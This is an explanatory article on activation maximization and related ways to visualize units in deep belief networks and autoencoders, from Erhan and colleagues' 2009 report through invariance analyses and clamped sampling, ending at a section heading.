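# Activation maximization on unsupervised deep networks, from the 2009 deep belief net visualizations to the 2012 cat neuron

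## Deep belief networks, autoencoders and why their higher layers were hard to inspect

Activation maximization shows what a single unit in a trained neural network responds to by searching for the input image that activates the unit most. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues named the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), a technical report from the Université de Montréal, and tried it on networks trained on unlabeled images. Groups at Stanford and Google worked on the same problem between roughly 2008 and 2012. The best-known result of the period is the "cat neuron" of 2012, a unit in a very large Google–Stanford network that responded more strongly to cat faces than to other pictures.

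That 2012 network was a sparse autoencoder. The Montreal group studied two other models, the deep belief network and the stacked denoising autoencoder. The three learn differently and allow different experiments after training.

### Units, weights and filters

A neural network of this sort consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a squashing function. In these years this was usually the sigmoid, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^−a), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The output is the unit's activation. Training adjusts the weights and biases.

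Each image in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so a unit in the first layer has 784 weights, one per pixel. A researcher can display these weights as a small picture, the unit's filter, by placing each weight at its pixel's position and coloring positive weights white and negative ones black. Filters learned from digits often look like pen strokes, while those learned from patches of natural photographs often look like edges at some angle.

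Before the sigmoid, the total input to a first-layer unit is a weighted sum of pixels. Among all images with the same norm, or overall size, the one that maximizes this sum is proportional to the weights. So a first-layer filter is already the image that activates its unit most strongly, as Erhan and colleagues point out.

A third-layer unit's weights can't be viewed this way, because they attach to second-layer units, which come in an arbitrary order and have no position in the image. Arranging 500 such weights in a grid would produce meaningless speckle. If units only computed weighted sums of their inputs, the three layers of weights would collapse into one matrix, W₃W₂W₁, and each row would be a filter over the pixels. But because there is a sigmoid between the layers, how much one pixel matters to a third-layer unit depends on the values of all the other pixels, and no fixed set of pixel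 weights can express that.

### The restricted Boltzmann machine

The building block of a deep belief network is the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a probabilistic model with a layer of visible units v, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units h. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit. The machine is called restricted because no two units in the same layer connect. Geoffrey Hinton recalled in his Nobel lecture that the original Boltzmann machine, which allowed connections within a layer, was too slow (University of Toronto, *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton delivers Nobel lecture alongside co-laureate*).

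An RBM assigns a number, the energy, to every joint state of its two layers. Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2009), in *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*, write it for units that are either 0 or 1 as

E(v, h) = −Σᵢⱼ vᵢWᵢⱼhⱼ − Σⱼ bⱼhⱼ − Σᵢ cᵢvᵢ

where W holds the weights and b and c the biases. The probability of a state is P(v, h) = exp(−E(v, h))/Z, so low energy means high probability. For real-valued pixels the energy gains a term ½Σᵢvᵢ², which makes the visible units Gaussian.

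The constant Z, which makes the probabilities add up to one, is a sum over all possible states. With 784 visible and 500 hidden binary units that is 2¹²⁸⁴ terms, and nobody can compute it directly. The conditional probabilities are easy, though. The energy contains no product of two hidden units, so once the visible layer is fixed each hidden unit is independent of the others. Switching hⱼ from 0 to 1 lowers the energy by bⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢWᵢⱼ, and from this follow the two distributions:

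P(hⱼ = 1 | v) = σ(bⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢWᵢⱼ)

P(vᵢ = 1 | h) = σ(cᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼhⱼ)

The first formula, for the hidden units given the visible ones, has the same form as an ordinary network layer, so researchers could train a layer as an RBM and then use it as a feedforward layer. Gibbs sampling alternates between the two formulas, sampling the hidden units given the visible ones and then the visible units given the hidden ones. If run for long enough, it produces samples from the model's distribution.

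Learning should make the training images probable. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, give the exact gradient of the log probability for one weight as a difference of two averages:

∂ log p(v)/∂Wᵢⱼ = ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ with the data in place − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ at equilibrium

For the first average, the program sets the visible units to a training image, samples the hidden units, and records how often the two units are on together. The second average is the same quantity measured after the machine has run freely until its state no longer depends on the starting image, which can take very many steps.

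Contrastive divergence is a shortcut that stops the chain after a small number n of full steps and uses the average found there. It approximately minimizes the difference KL(P⁰‖P^∞) − KL(Pⁿ‖P^∞), where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution is from another, P⁰ is the distribution of the data, Pⁿ the distribution after n steps and P^∞ the model's equilibrium. The minimization is only approximate because the method also ignores how Pⁿ itself shifts when the weights change. Larochelle, Erhan and colleagues (2007), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Architectures on Problems with Many Factors*, nevertheless describe it as a good approximation to the log-likelihood gradient, and it worked well enough for almost everyone to use it. However, what the units end up detecting is somewhat arbitrary. Erhan and colleagues found that changing the learning rate of contrastive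 divergence appeared to give qualitatively different filters.

### Stacking RBMs into a deep belief network

A single RBM has one layer of features. Hinton and colleagues built deeper models greedily, meaning one layer at a time without going back:

1. Train an RBM on the images.
2. Freeze its weights and convert every image into the activations of the hidden units.
3. Train a second RBM on those activations as if they were the data, and repeat for as many layers as desired.

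There is a mathematical reason to expect this to help. Let Q(h|v) be the distribution over hidden states that the frozen first layer assigns to an image. Then

log p(v) ≥ Σₕ Q(h|v)[log p(h) + log p(v|h)] − Σₕ Q(h|v) log Q(h|v)

After step 2, everything on the right is fixed except p(h), which the second RBM learns. If the second RBM starts out as the first one turned upside down, the two sides are initially equal. Any improvement to the second RBM then raises the bound, so the log probability of the data cannot drop below its starting value. The guarantee is weaker in practice because it assumes exact maximum-likelihood learning, and Hinton and colleagues acknowledge that it no longer holds under contrastive divergence. The starting condition also requires layers of equal size, which most real networks did not have.

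The finished stack is called a deep belief network (DBN). Its top two layers keep their two-way connections and still form an RBM, while the connections below them become one-way, running down toward the pixels. A separate upward pass, which initially uses the same weights in reverse, estimates the hidden units' values for a given image. This estimate is only approximate in the higher layers, so the computed response of a third-layer unit to an image may differ from what the probabilistic model implies.

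The 2006 network had hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units, with ten label units, one per digit, connected to the top layer. It had about 1.7 million weights. Greedy training took a few hours per layer and gave an error rate of 2.49% on the MNIST test images. A long second phase, which adjusted all the layers together, reduced this to 1.25%. The best support vector machine, a strong standard classifier at the time, had an error rate of 1.4% on the same version of the task.

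A DBN models the data as well as classifying it, so it can also produce images. The program samples the top two layers back and forth until they settle, then passes the result down once, layer by layer, to the pixels. If it holds the label unit for "3" on during sampling, it produces images of threes. Hinton and colleagues also started the top layers from random noise and drew an image every 20 iterations to show a digit forming. They headed this part of the paper "Looking into the Mind of a Neural Network", insisted that they did not mean "mind" as a metaphor, and listed the ease of interpreting the deep hidden layers as an advantage of the model.

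This seems right for the network as a whole and for the label units, but it is optimistic for the hidden units. Everyone knew in advance what the ten label units stood for, because the labels came with the data. The 3,000 hidden units had no names, and a generated image shows the joint effect of a great many of them. A convincing image of a three is good evidence that the network has modeled threes, but it doesn't show what a single unit, such as unit 217 in the second layer, contributes.

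### Autoencoders and the denoising variant

An autoencoder learns a similar representation by training to reproduce its input, without using probabilities over hidden states. An encoder turns the input x into a code y = σ(Wx + b), a decoder turns the code into a reconstruction z = σ(W′y + b′), and training adjusts the weights to bring z close to x.

The obvious danger is that the network learns to copy. If the code has at least as many units as the input, nothing forces the weights to pick up any structure in the images. The traditional remedy was a bottleneck, a code smaller than the input. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, proposed damaging the input instead. For each training image the program picks a fixed proportion ν of the pixels at random and sets them to 0. At ν = 25%, an MNIST digit loses 196 of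 its 784 pixels. The encoder sees only the damaged copy x̃, but the loss compares the reconstruction with the clean original:

L(x, z) = −Σₖ [xₖ log zₖ + (1 − xₖ) log(1 − zₖ)], with z computed from x̃

The network can no longer just copy its input, because the copy would contain the holes. To fill them in, it has to use regularities that connect each pixel to the others, such as the continuity of strokes.

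Denoising autoencoders stack greedily, as RBMs do, with the code of one serving as the input to the next. Corruption applies only while a layer is training. Once trained, the layer passes clean activations to the next one.

Vincent and colleagues compared the first-layer filters at several noise levels. With no corruption, many filters stayed close to uniform grey. With more corruption they became blob and stroke detectors, and at the highest levels a few resembled whole characters. Classification also improved in most cases. On digits pasted over photographic backgrounds, a three-layer network of ordinary autoencoders had an error rate of 23.00%, and the denoising version had 16.68%. On random-noise backgrounds, however, a three-layer DBN had a lower error rate than the denoising network, 6.73% against 10.38%.

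Autoencoders lack the DBN's procedure for generating images from the top down, which made their upper layers harder to inspect. Vincent and colleagues describe a way to draw samples from a denoising autoencoder, but it starts from corrupted training images, not from the state of a hidden unit. A method for inspecting both kinds of network therefore could not rely on sampling.

### Sparsity

A third technique in much of this work, including the 2012 network, was sparsity, which means that only a small fraction of the units are active for any one image. Researchers added a penalty to enforce this mainly because their models had become overcomplete, with more hidden units than inputs. The first layer of one network by Lee and colleagues had 24 groups of hidden units, each with about as many units as the image had pixels. An overcomplete model can learn trivial solutions, such as one detector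 per pixel. Lee and colleagues used a penalty that pushed the average activation of every hidden unit towards a small constant. When they removed it, the network no longer learned oriented edges.

That result is specific to their model. The denoising autoencoders of Erhan and colleagues learned edge-like filters from natural image patches with corrupted inputs and no sparsity penalty. Input corruption and sparsity penalties are partly interchangeable, since both stop an overcomplete network from simply copying its input. Sparsity also helps with inspection, because looking for what a unit's active images have in common is much more useful when the unit is on for a few images in a hundred than when it is half on for all of them.

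### Why train on unlabeled images first

Most of these networks had a practical purpose, usually classification. Until about 2006, researchers mostly thought that training networks with many layers was impractical, because the optimization tended to get stuck near poor solutions. Larochelle and colleagues name one exception, convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights at every position in the image. Unsupervised pretraining offered a way around the problem for other deep networks. The layers first learn one by one from unlabeled images. The resulting weights are then the starting point for ordinary training with labels, called fine-tuning.

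Hinton and colleagues also argued that generative models can learn many more parameters without overfitting, because a model that has to account for the image gets many more constraints from each example than one that only predicts the label. A label that picks one of ten digits carries at most about 3.3 bits, far less than the image itself. Images were also plentiful, but few had labels.

Pretraining produced convincing results. Larochelle and colleagues compared pretrained networks with support vector machines and shallow networks on eight problems, including rotated digits, cluttered digits and simple shapes, and a pretrained three-layer network was among the best on seven of them. But a low error rate can only show that the upper layers hold something useful for telling digits apart, not what it is. In the same paper, they wrote that the upper layers of a DBN "are supposed to represent"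 more abstract concepts, which suggests an assumption rather than a finding. Vincent and colleagues wrote more bluntly that little was understood about what makes a representation good for initializing a deep network. By 2009 papers routinely printed pictures of first-layer filters, but Erhan and colleagues pointed out that such qualitative analysis was still missing for the layers above.

### Preferred stimuli and the grandmother neuron

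Neuroscientists had faced much the same question about the brain for half a century. Their standard method was to record from one cell, show the animal many things, and describe the cell by whatever made it fire most. In the classic case, from 1958, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had been recording from a cell in a cat's visual cortex for hours, with no response to their spots of light. When they slid another slide into the apparatus, the cell "went off like a machine gun", in Hubel's words, which *The life of the cortical column* quotes. *Wider Than the Sky* recounts that the cells responded to lines at specific angles. Since then, it has been normal to describe a cell in the visual system as preferring, for example, vertical bars.

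A cell's preferred or optimal stimulus is the x that maximizes its response f(x) over the stimuli the experimenter allows. DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, explain that this stimulus can mislead because the response may have a ridge instead of a single peak. Many different stimuli along the ridge do equally well, and a single example does not reveal the others. Many cells also fire more as contrast rises, so the search is only informative if the experimenter fixes the overall energy of the stimulus. The optimum is also hard to find, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, describe the traditional method as a mix of intuition, earlier studies and luck. Some physiologists did automate the search. An early program called ALOPEX changed the stimulus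 at random, checked which changes went along with more firing in a frog's visual system, and continued in those directions.

An artificial network is much easier to study than a living neuron. The researcher has all the weights, can present millions of images without tiring a cell, and can calculate which change to each pixel would raise the response, although the ridges are still a problem.

The extreme version of this view is the grandmother neuron, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one particular person or category. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the name to a joke Jerome Lettvin told in a 1969 lecture at MIT, about a fictional surgeon who removed the cells encoding a patient's mother and then moved on to grandmothers. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had independently proposed similar "gnostic units" for complex objects such as faces.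 Cells seemed to become more specialized at each stage of visual processing, so it was natural to wonder how specialized they could get. Hubel doubted that grandmother neurons existed but admitted he had no good alternative.

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) came closest to finding a neuron that responds to one particular person, in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. They recorded from eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons, and showed them photographs of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. One cell fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and hardly at all for the other 80 images, some of which showed her with Brad Pitt. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and her written name, so shared visual features can't explain its responses.

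These were the striking cases among 993 recorded signals (343 from single cells, the rest from small groups of cells that the electrodes could not separate). In all, 132 signals responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different views of the same person, place, animal or thing. Eight of the 51 did so for two different individuals or objects. The team chose most of its test pictures because they had set off a cell in an earlier session that day. This was sensible with half an hour per patient, but it makes the counts a poor estimate of how common such cells are.

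Quian Quiroga and colleagues explicitly declined to claim that there is one cell per person. They had tried only a tiny fraction of all possible images, and if each cell had a single target, finding it with about ninety pictures would have been an extraordinary coincidence. The Aniston cell also responded to her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. Quian Quiroga later estimated that each such cell responds to a few dozen of the many thousands of images a person can recognize, and that about a million cells respond to any given image, Discover (2009) reported. Roy (2013) disputed this reading in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, arguing that the brain uses grandmother cells widely and listing Quian Quiroga among the opponents of the idea.

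## Gradient ascent: searching for the image that excites one unit most

Quian Quiroga's team had time to show each patient about ninety pictures. With an artificial network, a researcher can test the whole training set and keep the images that activate a chosen unit most. Erhan and colleagues considered doing this and saw several difficulties. The researcher has to decide how many images to keep for each unit and then work out what they have in common. Only part of each image may drive the unit, and it is hard to tell which part by looking. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give the example of a unit that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, where either could be responsible. They add that the training set may not contain the images that would excite a unit most.

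The Montreal group treated the problem as one of optimization and constructed the image pixel by pixel instead of choosing among existing images.

### The objective and the procedure

Let hᵢⱼ(θ, x) be the activation of unit i in layer j when the input is the image x. The symbol θ stands for all the weights and biases of the trained network, which stay fixed throughout. Activation maximization looks for

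x* = arg max hᵢⱼ(θ, x) over all x with ‖x‖ = ρ

The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and the researcher sets ρ in advance.

In the Montreal report, h is the total input to the unit plus its bias, before the sigmoid. Because the sigmoid always rises with its input, the image that maximizes h also maximizes the sigmoid's output. But the sigmoid is almost flat when its output is near 0 or 1, so a search that maximized the output directly would have a very small gradient to follow there.

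The search uses the gradient, which measures how fast the unit's activation would rise if each pixel's value increased. Backpropagation, the standard routine for training networks, computes the gradient for all the pixels in one backward pass. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the procedure closely resembles training, except that the program adjusts the image instead of the weights.

The search then runs as follows:

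1. Start from noise, drawing each pixel independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the unit's activation and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
3. Add the gradient, multiplied by a step size, to the image.
4. Rescale the image so that its norm equals the average norm of the images in the dataset.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the activation hardly increases any more.

Erhan and colleagues ran gradient ascent for each unit from nine different noise images and kept the result with the highest activation. They had little to tune besides the step size and a cap on the number of steps, and one step size worked best for all the units in a layer.

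The procedure needs only gradients from the network, so it works on both deep belief networks and autoencoders. The Google–Stanford group used it in 2012 on the cat neuron, which was part of an autoencoder. In a deep belief network, the search maximizes the unit's approximate response, computed by the upward pass, so the image describes the network as a feature extractor, and perhaps less exactly as a model of the data.

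### An example with two pixels

Take an image with only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a second-layer unit with two inputs. One input is a first-layer unit that computes σ(2x₁), to which the second-layer unit attaches a weight of +1. The other computes σ(x₂) and gets a weight of −1. All biases are 0, so

h = σ(2x₁) − σ(x₂)

The images of norm 1 lie on a circle. Suppose the search starts at (0.6, 0.8), where h = 0.77 − 0.69 = 0.08. The slope of the sigmoid at a is σ(a)(1 − σ(a)), which makes the gradient at this point

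(2σ(1.2)(1 − σ(1.2)), −σ(0.8)(1 − σ(0.8))) ≈ (0.36, −0.21)

Raising the first pixel would help and raising the second would hurt. With a step size of 1, the image moves to (0.96, 0.59). This has a norm of 1.12, so the program divides both pixels by 1.12 and arrives at about (0.85, 0.52), where h is 0.22. Further steps continue around the circle:

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
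| 1 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.98 | −0.20 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.94 | −0.35 | 0.45 |
| Optimum | 0.78 | −0.62 | 0.48 |

At the optimum the gradient is about (0.29, −0.23), not zero, and it points straight out from the center of the circle. A further step only makes the image vector longer, and rescaling brings it back to where it was.

### Why the norm is fixed and the pixel range is not

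Without the rescaling, the search in this example would never end, because h approaches 1 as x₁ grows and x₂ falls but never reaches it. The problem is easier to see with a first-layer unit. Its weighted sum of pixels doubles when every pixel value doubles, so an unconstrained search could keep raising the contrast.

A unit's preferred pattern also depends on ρ, which sets the image's contrast. When ρ is very small, each sigmoid in the example is nearly a straight line, and the best direction is (0.89, −0.45), with most of the weight on the first pixel. At ρ = 1 the best direction is (0.78, −0.62). At ρ = 5 the optimum is near (2.7, −4.2), and the second pixel matters more because σ(2x₁) saturates early and increasing x₁ further adds almost nothing.

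*On the analysis and interpretation of inhomogeneous quadratic forms as receptive fields* (Berkes and Wiskott, 2006) had described the same dependence for a simpler kind of unit. Berkes and Wiskott usually set the norm to the mean norm of the inputs, so that the optimal image would be representative of a typical input, and Erhan and colleagues made the same choice. Berkes and Wiskott also point out that physiologists sometimes fix the contrast instead, which can lead to a different optimum. A striped pattern has to become fainter as it spreads over a larger area if the norm is fixed, but not if the contrast is.

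MNIST pixels lie between 0 and 1, but the Montreal search was free to leave that range. Erhan and colleagues tried restricting the search to it and got worse results. They argued that they were looking for something like a filter, which does not have to be a valid image. The two-pixel unit suggests one reason why the restriction hurts. If both pixels had to stay between 0 and 1, the best image would be (1, 0), with h = 0.38 instead of 0.48. The second pixel would be 0, as it would if it had no effect on the unit, and only a negative value shows that light there suppresses the unit.

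The drawback of this freedom is that the network never saw a digit with negative pixels. Berkes and Wiskott had warned that an optimal stimulus can be an atypical, artificial input that drives a unit into an unusual state, while quite different inputs account for most of its activity in practice. They added that this would be noticeable because the unit's response to the optimal stimulus would lie far outside its normal range. Erhan and colleagues could easily have checked this, but they do not report how the activations they reached compare with those for real digits.

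### The Montreal experiment

The group trained each type of network on two datasets. One was an extended version of MNIST, with 2.5 million training images generated by applying random elastic deformations to the digits. The other was a set of 100,000 patches of 12 × 12 pixels, cut from photographs of natural scenes after whitening, which removes much of the correlation between neighboring pixels.

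The deep belief network had three layers. The stacked denoising autoencoder corrupted its input with salt-and-pepper noise, which sets a random subset of pixels to 0 or 1 with equal probability. Erhan and colleagues thought this suited natural images better than setting pixels only to 0.

For MNIST, they displayed the networks after unsupervised training alone. Labels still indirectly influenced which networks they displayed, because they chose the layer sizes, learning rates and noise level by how well each network classified validation digits after fine-tuning. They had no such criterion for the natural image patches, so they used reconstruction error.

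The third-layer images were more complicated than the first-layer filters. On MNIST, some looked like what the group called "pseudo-digits". On natural patches, the second layer of the deep belief network contained gratings (patterns of parallel stripes), while the features in the second and third layers of the denoising autoencoder included corner detectors. The two kinds of network learned quite different features from the same data. The observations were similar after supervised training.

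Erhan and colleagues were most surprised by how little the starting point mattered. Most of the nine noise images led to roughly the same pattern and reached similar activations. They expected otherwise because a third-layer unit's response is a highly non-convex function of the pixels, and such functions can have many separate peaks where a search may get stuck. They concluded that "either we are consistently lucky" or the units' responses tend to have a single peak.

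They also tested whether the patterns were specific to their units. They fed the image found for unit i into the network and recorded the activation of every unit j, this time after the sigmoid. Then they normalized each unit's responses so that units that are on for almost any input would not dominate the comparison. In the resulting grid, the strong values lay along the diagonal, where i = j, so the images mostly excited the units they were made for. This is evidence that the search had not found one generic pattern that excites the whole layer. It is weaker evidence of how a unit behaves on real images, and the normalization hides the units that respond to everything. The result also does not hold in general. Nguyen and colleagues report that in a later network that classified photographs, the image for "hartebeest" was likely to strongly excite the unit for "impala" too, since the two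 antelopes look alike.

For the natural image patches, Erhan and colleagues chose the first-layer RBM with the lowest reconstruction error. Its filters looked poor because they lacked the smooth, localized edges that the denoising autoencoder had learned. Other researchers had obtained such edges with RBMs, but in the Montreal experiments the RBMs that learned them never had the lowest reconstruction error. Yet in the second layer of the network built on this RBM, activation maximization produced a mixture of gratings and edge-like patterns. Erhan and colleagues wrote that they might have dismissed the model if they had looked only at its first layer.

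This is a fair warning against judging a deep network by its first-layer filters. It is harder to say whether the second layer had learned something interesting, because the search was not run on an untrained network for comparison.

### How much the single peak shows

Erhan and colleagues reported that the search no longer converged on a single image when they moved from patches of 12 × 12 pixels to patches of 20 × 20. They suggested that MNIST and the small patches are both simple distributions, and that this could be why the method had worked on them. They thought it was perhaps unrealistic to expect a simple picture of a higher unit for larger images, but they hoped convolutional networks would help.

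The variety of the images seems to matter more than the number of pixels. Pixel count can't be the whole explanation, because the search converged on MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, while a 20 × 20 patch has only 400. Digits are centered strokes on an empty background, and a 12 × 12 patch has room for little more than an edge or a corner. A larger patch can contain several edges in many arrangements, and a unit may respond about equally to a number of those arrangements.

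The group's choice of starting points was also a weakness. Each pixel started at a random value between 0 and 1, so every start was a grey image with noise on top. For images with hundreds of pixels, two such starts have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 and are roughly 41° apart, while two random directions from the whole sphere would almost always be close to 90° apart. The nine searches therefore all began in the same region of the sphere and could have missed a peak on the far side. The agreement on simpler data still carries some information, because the failure on 20 × 20 patches shows that searches of this kind can end up in different places when the units are complicated enough.

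The published evidence is also weaker than the summary of it suggests. In the report's introduction, the group wrote that the maximum was found consistently for "all the random initializations tested", but in the results section they wrote "most". For each dataset, they showed the results from different initializations for four third-layer units, all from the denoising autoencoder. They gave no figure for how similar the images were or how many units behaved this way.

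Searches that start from different random images can also agree on one pattern and still miss much of what excites the unit. Nguyen and colleagues note that such searches often converge to similar results in much larger networks trained to classify photographs, too. Some units in those networks are known to respond to several distinct kinds of image. One face unit, for example, responded to the faces of both humans and lions.

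Erhan and colleagues wrote that some of their units had the characteristics of complex cells, which are cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bar or grating at a certain angle whatever its phase, meaning the position of its stripes. If a unit responded equally to every phase, its best images would form a ridge of equally good images, and nine random starts should have produced gratings at various phases. Nine nearly identical images would therefore be evidence that the unit doesn't respond equally to every phase, and a single image isn't enough to show that it does.

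### Exact optima for quadratic units

Erhan and colleagues described activation maximization as new to the best of their knowledge, and they did not cite Berkes and Wiskott. But Berkes and Wiskott's 2006 paper already contains the central idea of maximizing a unit's response over images of fixed norm. Berkes and Wiskott also went further by examining how the response changes around the maximum. Erhan and colleagues contributed the use of gradient ascent to search for the maximum in deep networks, where no exact solution is available.

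Berkes and Wiskott studied units whose response is a quadratic function of the pixels:

g(x) = ½xᵀHx + fᵀx + c

The matrix H describes how pairs of pixels act together, f holds ordinary filter weights and c is a constant. The units came from a model of complex cells. The model used slow feature analysis, an algorithm that searches for functions whose output changes as slowly as possible over time, to learn them from image sequences made by sliding, rotating and zooming a 16 × 16 window over natural images.

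For such a unit, no random starts are necessary. At the maximum on a sphere of radius r, the gradient Hx + f has to point directly outward, just as in the two-pixel example. This gives Hx + f = λx for some number λ, or

x = (λI − H)⁻¹f

At the maximum, λ cannot be smaller than the largest eigenvalue of H. Above that value, the norm of x falls steadily as λ rises, so the program can find the λ that makes the norm equal r by bisection. For almost every unit, the optimal image was an edge-like patch of stripes, which agrees with recordings from the visual cortex.

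If f is zero, the maximum is the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, scaled to norm r. An image and its photographic negative then give the same response, so even this very simple unit has two peaks.

Berkes and Wiskott thought the optimal stimulus alone did not fully describe a unit, so they also asked which changes to the optimal image the unit tolerates. Except in degenerate cases, the response falls in every direction from the maximum, so the unit is not strictly invariant to any change there. At an ordinary point, a whole surface of images produces exactly the same response, but this surface has so many dimensions that most changes along it mean nothing to a human observer. Berkes and Wiskott therefore looked for the directions in which the response falls most slowly from its peak.

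Let x⁺ be the optimal image and w a direction along the sphere. The second derivative of the response in that direction is

wᵀHw − (x⁺ᵀHx⁺ + fᵀx⁺)/r²

It is negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more slowly the response falls. Only the first term depends on w, so the most invariant direction is an eigenvector of H restricted to directions along the sphere. To display this direction, the program moves the image along a great circle until the response drops below 80% of the maximum or the image has moved 90° along the circle. One unit still gave 99.6% of its maximum response after the image moved 90° in a direction that shifted the phase of the stripes. In another direction, which rotated the stripes, the unit's response dropped below 80% at 55°.

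Without these numbers, a researcher looking at the optimal image, a striped patch, could not tell that this unit is nearly insensitive to phase but fairly sensitive to angle.

Every unit has some direction in which its response falls most slowly, so Berkes and Wiskott needed a baseline for judging whether that fall was unusually slow. They generated random quadratic units, adjusted them to have the same output mean and variance on the image data, and collected 50,000 second derivatives from them. By this standard, 28% of the invariances in the trained units were significant, and 46 of the 50 units had at least three. The most invariant direction, the phase shift, was significant in every unit. The Montreal images from 2009 came with no comparable test.

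### Invariances in deeper networks

In 2010, a Stanford group that included Quoc Le and Andrew Ng extended this analysis to tiled convolutional networks, in which units at different positions share some but not all of their weights. Stanford's *Algorithm details for visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances* describes the method. The program finds the optimal image on the unit sphere and numerically computes the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) there, using it in place of H. The eigenvectors along the sphere give the most and least invariant directions. The program then makes a video by moving along each direction for as long as the activation stays above 70% of its maximum.

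Stanford's *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks* examines one unit in detail. The unit belonged to a one-layer network trained on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and took a 10 × 10 pixel window as input. Its optimal image looked like an edge. Changes of position, angle and size were among its five most invariant directions. In the least invariant direction, the two sides of the edge rotated opposite ways, which suggests that the unit is sensitive to whether the sides of a line are parallel.

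The Stanford group also looked at units with random weights. Some of these had grating-like optimal images too, but their invariant directions were often messy and did not correspond to any recognizable transformation. A grating-like optimal image is therefore not proof of learning, which weakens the argument from the Montreal deep belief network, where gratings in the second layer were part of the evidence that the model had learned something. The architectures differ, though, and a fully connected network with random weights may well produce nothing like a grating. The Stanford comparison is also based on example videos, which the group describes as representative, and not on a count like that of Berkes and Wiskott.

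In a 2010 technical report, *Understanding Representations Learned in Deep Architectures*, Erhan, Courville and Bengio in Montreal set out to find what the upper layers are invariant to, as well as what excites them most. In a talk he gave as a doctoral student, *Understanding Deep Architectures and the Effect of Unsupervised Pre-training*, Erhan described work in progress on tools to visualize the "invariance manifold" of an upper-layer unit, roughly the connected family of images over which its response stays high. He said these manifolds were interpretable and made it possible to compare ways of pretraining a network. This was a considerable change from 2009, when a single image was supposed to characterize the unit well.

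Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, criticized both approaches. They wrote that the 2009 method needs careful initialization and reveals nothing about invariances. They are clearly right about invariances, but the complaint about initialization fits the 20 × 20 patches better than the main experiments, where plain noise was enough. They also objected that the Hessian method's quadratic approximation around one image captures the invariances of higher layers poorly, because those invariances are extremely complex. Berkes and Wiskott had themselves said that their definition holds only close to the optimum, and that they followed a path further out just for display.

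Tsai and Cox (2016), in *Characterizing Visual Representations within Convolutional Neural Networks*, avoided the approximation by searching at set distances. At fixed angles from the optimal image, from 18° up to 90°, they looked for the images of fixed norm with the highest and lowest responses. They name this distance constraint as one of the main differences from the 2010 Montreal method. The baseline is a unit that just adds up weighted pixels, whose response falls as the cosine of the angle in every direction. Highest responses above this curve indicate invariance, and lowest responses below it indicate selectivity.

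Tsai and Cox applied the method to 3,200 units from randomly generated networks with one convolutional layer and 3,200 from networks with two. Units from both kinds of network could be invariant, but only those from the two-layer networks were more selective than the baseline. In the one-layer networks, the invariant paths were mostly clean changes of phase. This seems to conflict with the Stanford observation that random units have messy invariances, although the two studies used different architectures and Tsai and Cox illustrated their paths with units from their best-performing networks. If phase invariance can arise without training, finding it in a trained unit is weak evidence that the unit learned it from the data.

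## Sampling from a unit and adding up filters: two other ways to draw it

Erhan and colleagues compared gradient ascent with two other ways of visualizing units in their deep belief networks. One, which they believed to be new, was to hold a single unit on and let the network generate images. The other, from earlier work at Stanford, was to add up the filters of the layer below.

### Holding one unit on

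A deep belief network can generate images, so a researcher can look at what it generates when a particular hidden unit is on. For unit i in layer j, clamped sampling works as follows:

1. Ignore any layers above j. Layers j − 1 and j then form an RBM at the top of the network.
2. Set hᵢⱼ to 1 and start the other units from random values.
3. Sample all the units in layer j − 1 given layer j, then all the units in layer j except hᵢⱼ given layer j − 1.
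4. Keep repeating step 3. After every 100 repetitions, pass the current state of layer j − 1 down through the lower layers to the pixels and save the image.
5. Average the saved images.

The average estimates E[x | hᵢⱼ = 1], the expected image given that the unit is on. Essentially the only thing to tune is the number of samples.

The idea came from Hinton and colleagues, who had generated images of a chosen digit by holding its label unit on. They fixed all ten label units, one at 1 and the others at 0, while the Montreal procedure fixes one hidden unit and leaves the rest of its layer free. With unit i clamped, a unit k in the layer below turns on with probability

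σ(cₖ + Wₖᵢ + Σₗ Wₖₗhₗ)

where the sum runs over every unit in layer j other than i. Clamping a unit therefore just adds its weights to the biases of the layer below. All the other units still push towards a probable image, so the samples tend to be complete images, and unit i may have contributed only a small part of each.

Sampling from a unit also ignores the layers above it. For a second-layer unit i in a three-layer network, the samples come from the two-layer model. In the full model, the third layer would change which combinations of second-layer units are probable, and therefore which images are associated with unit i.

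### When the chain gets stuck

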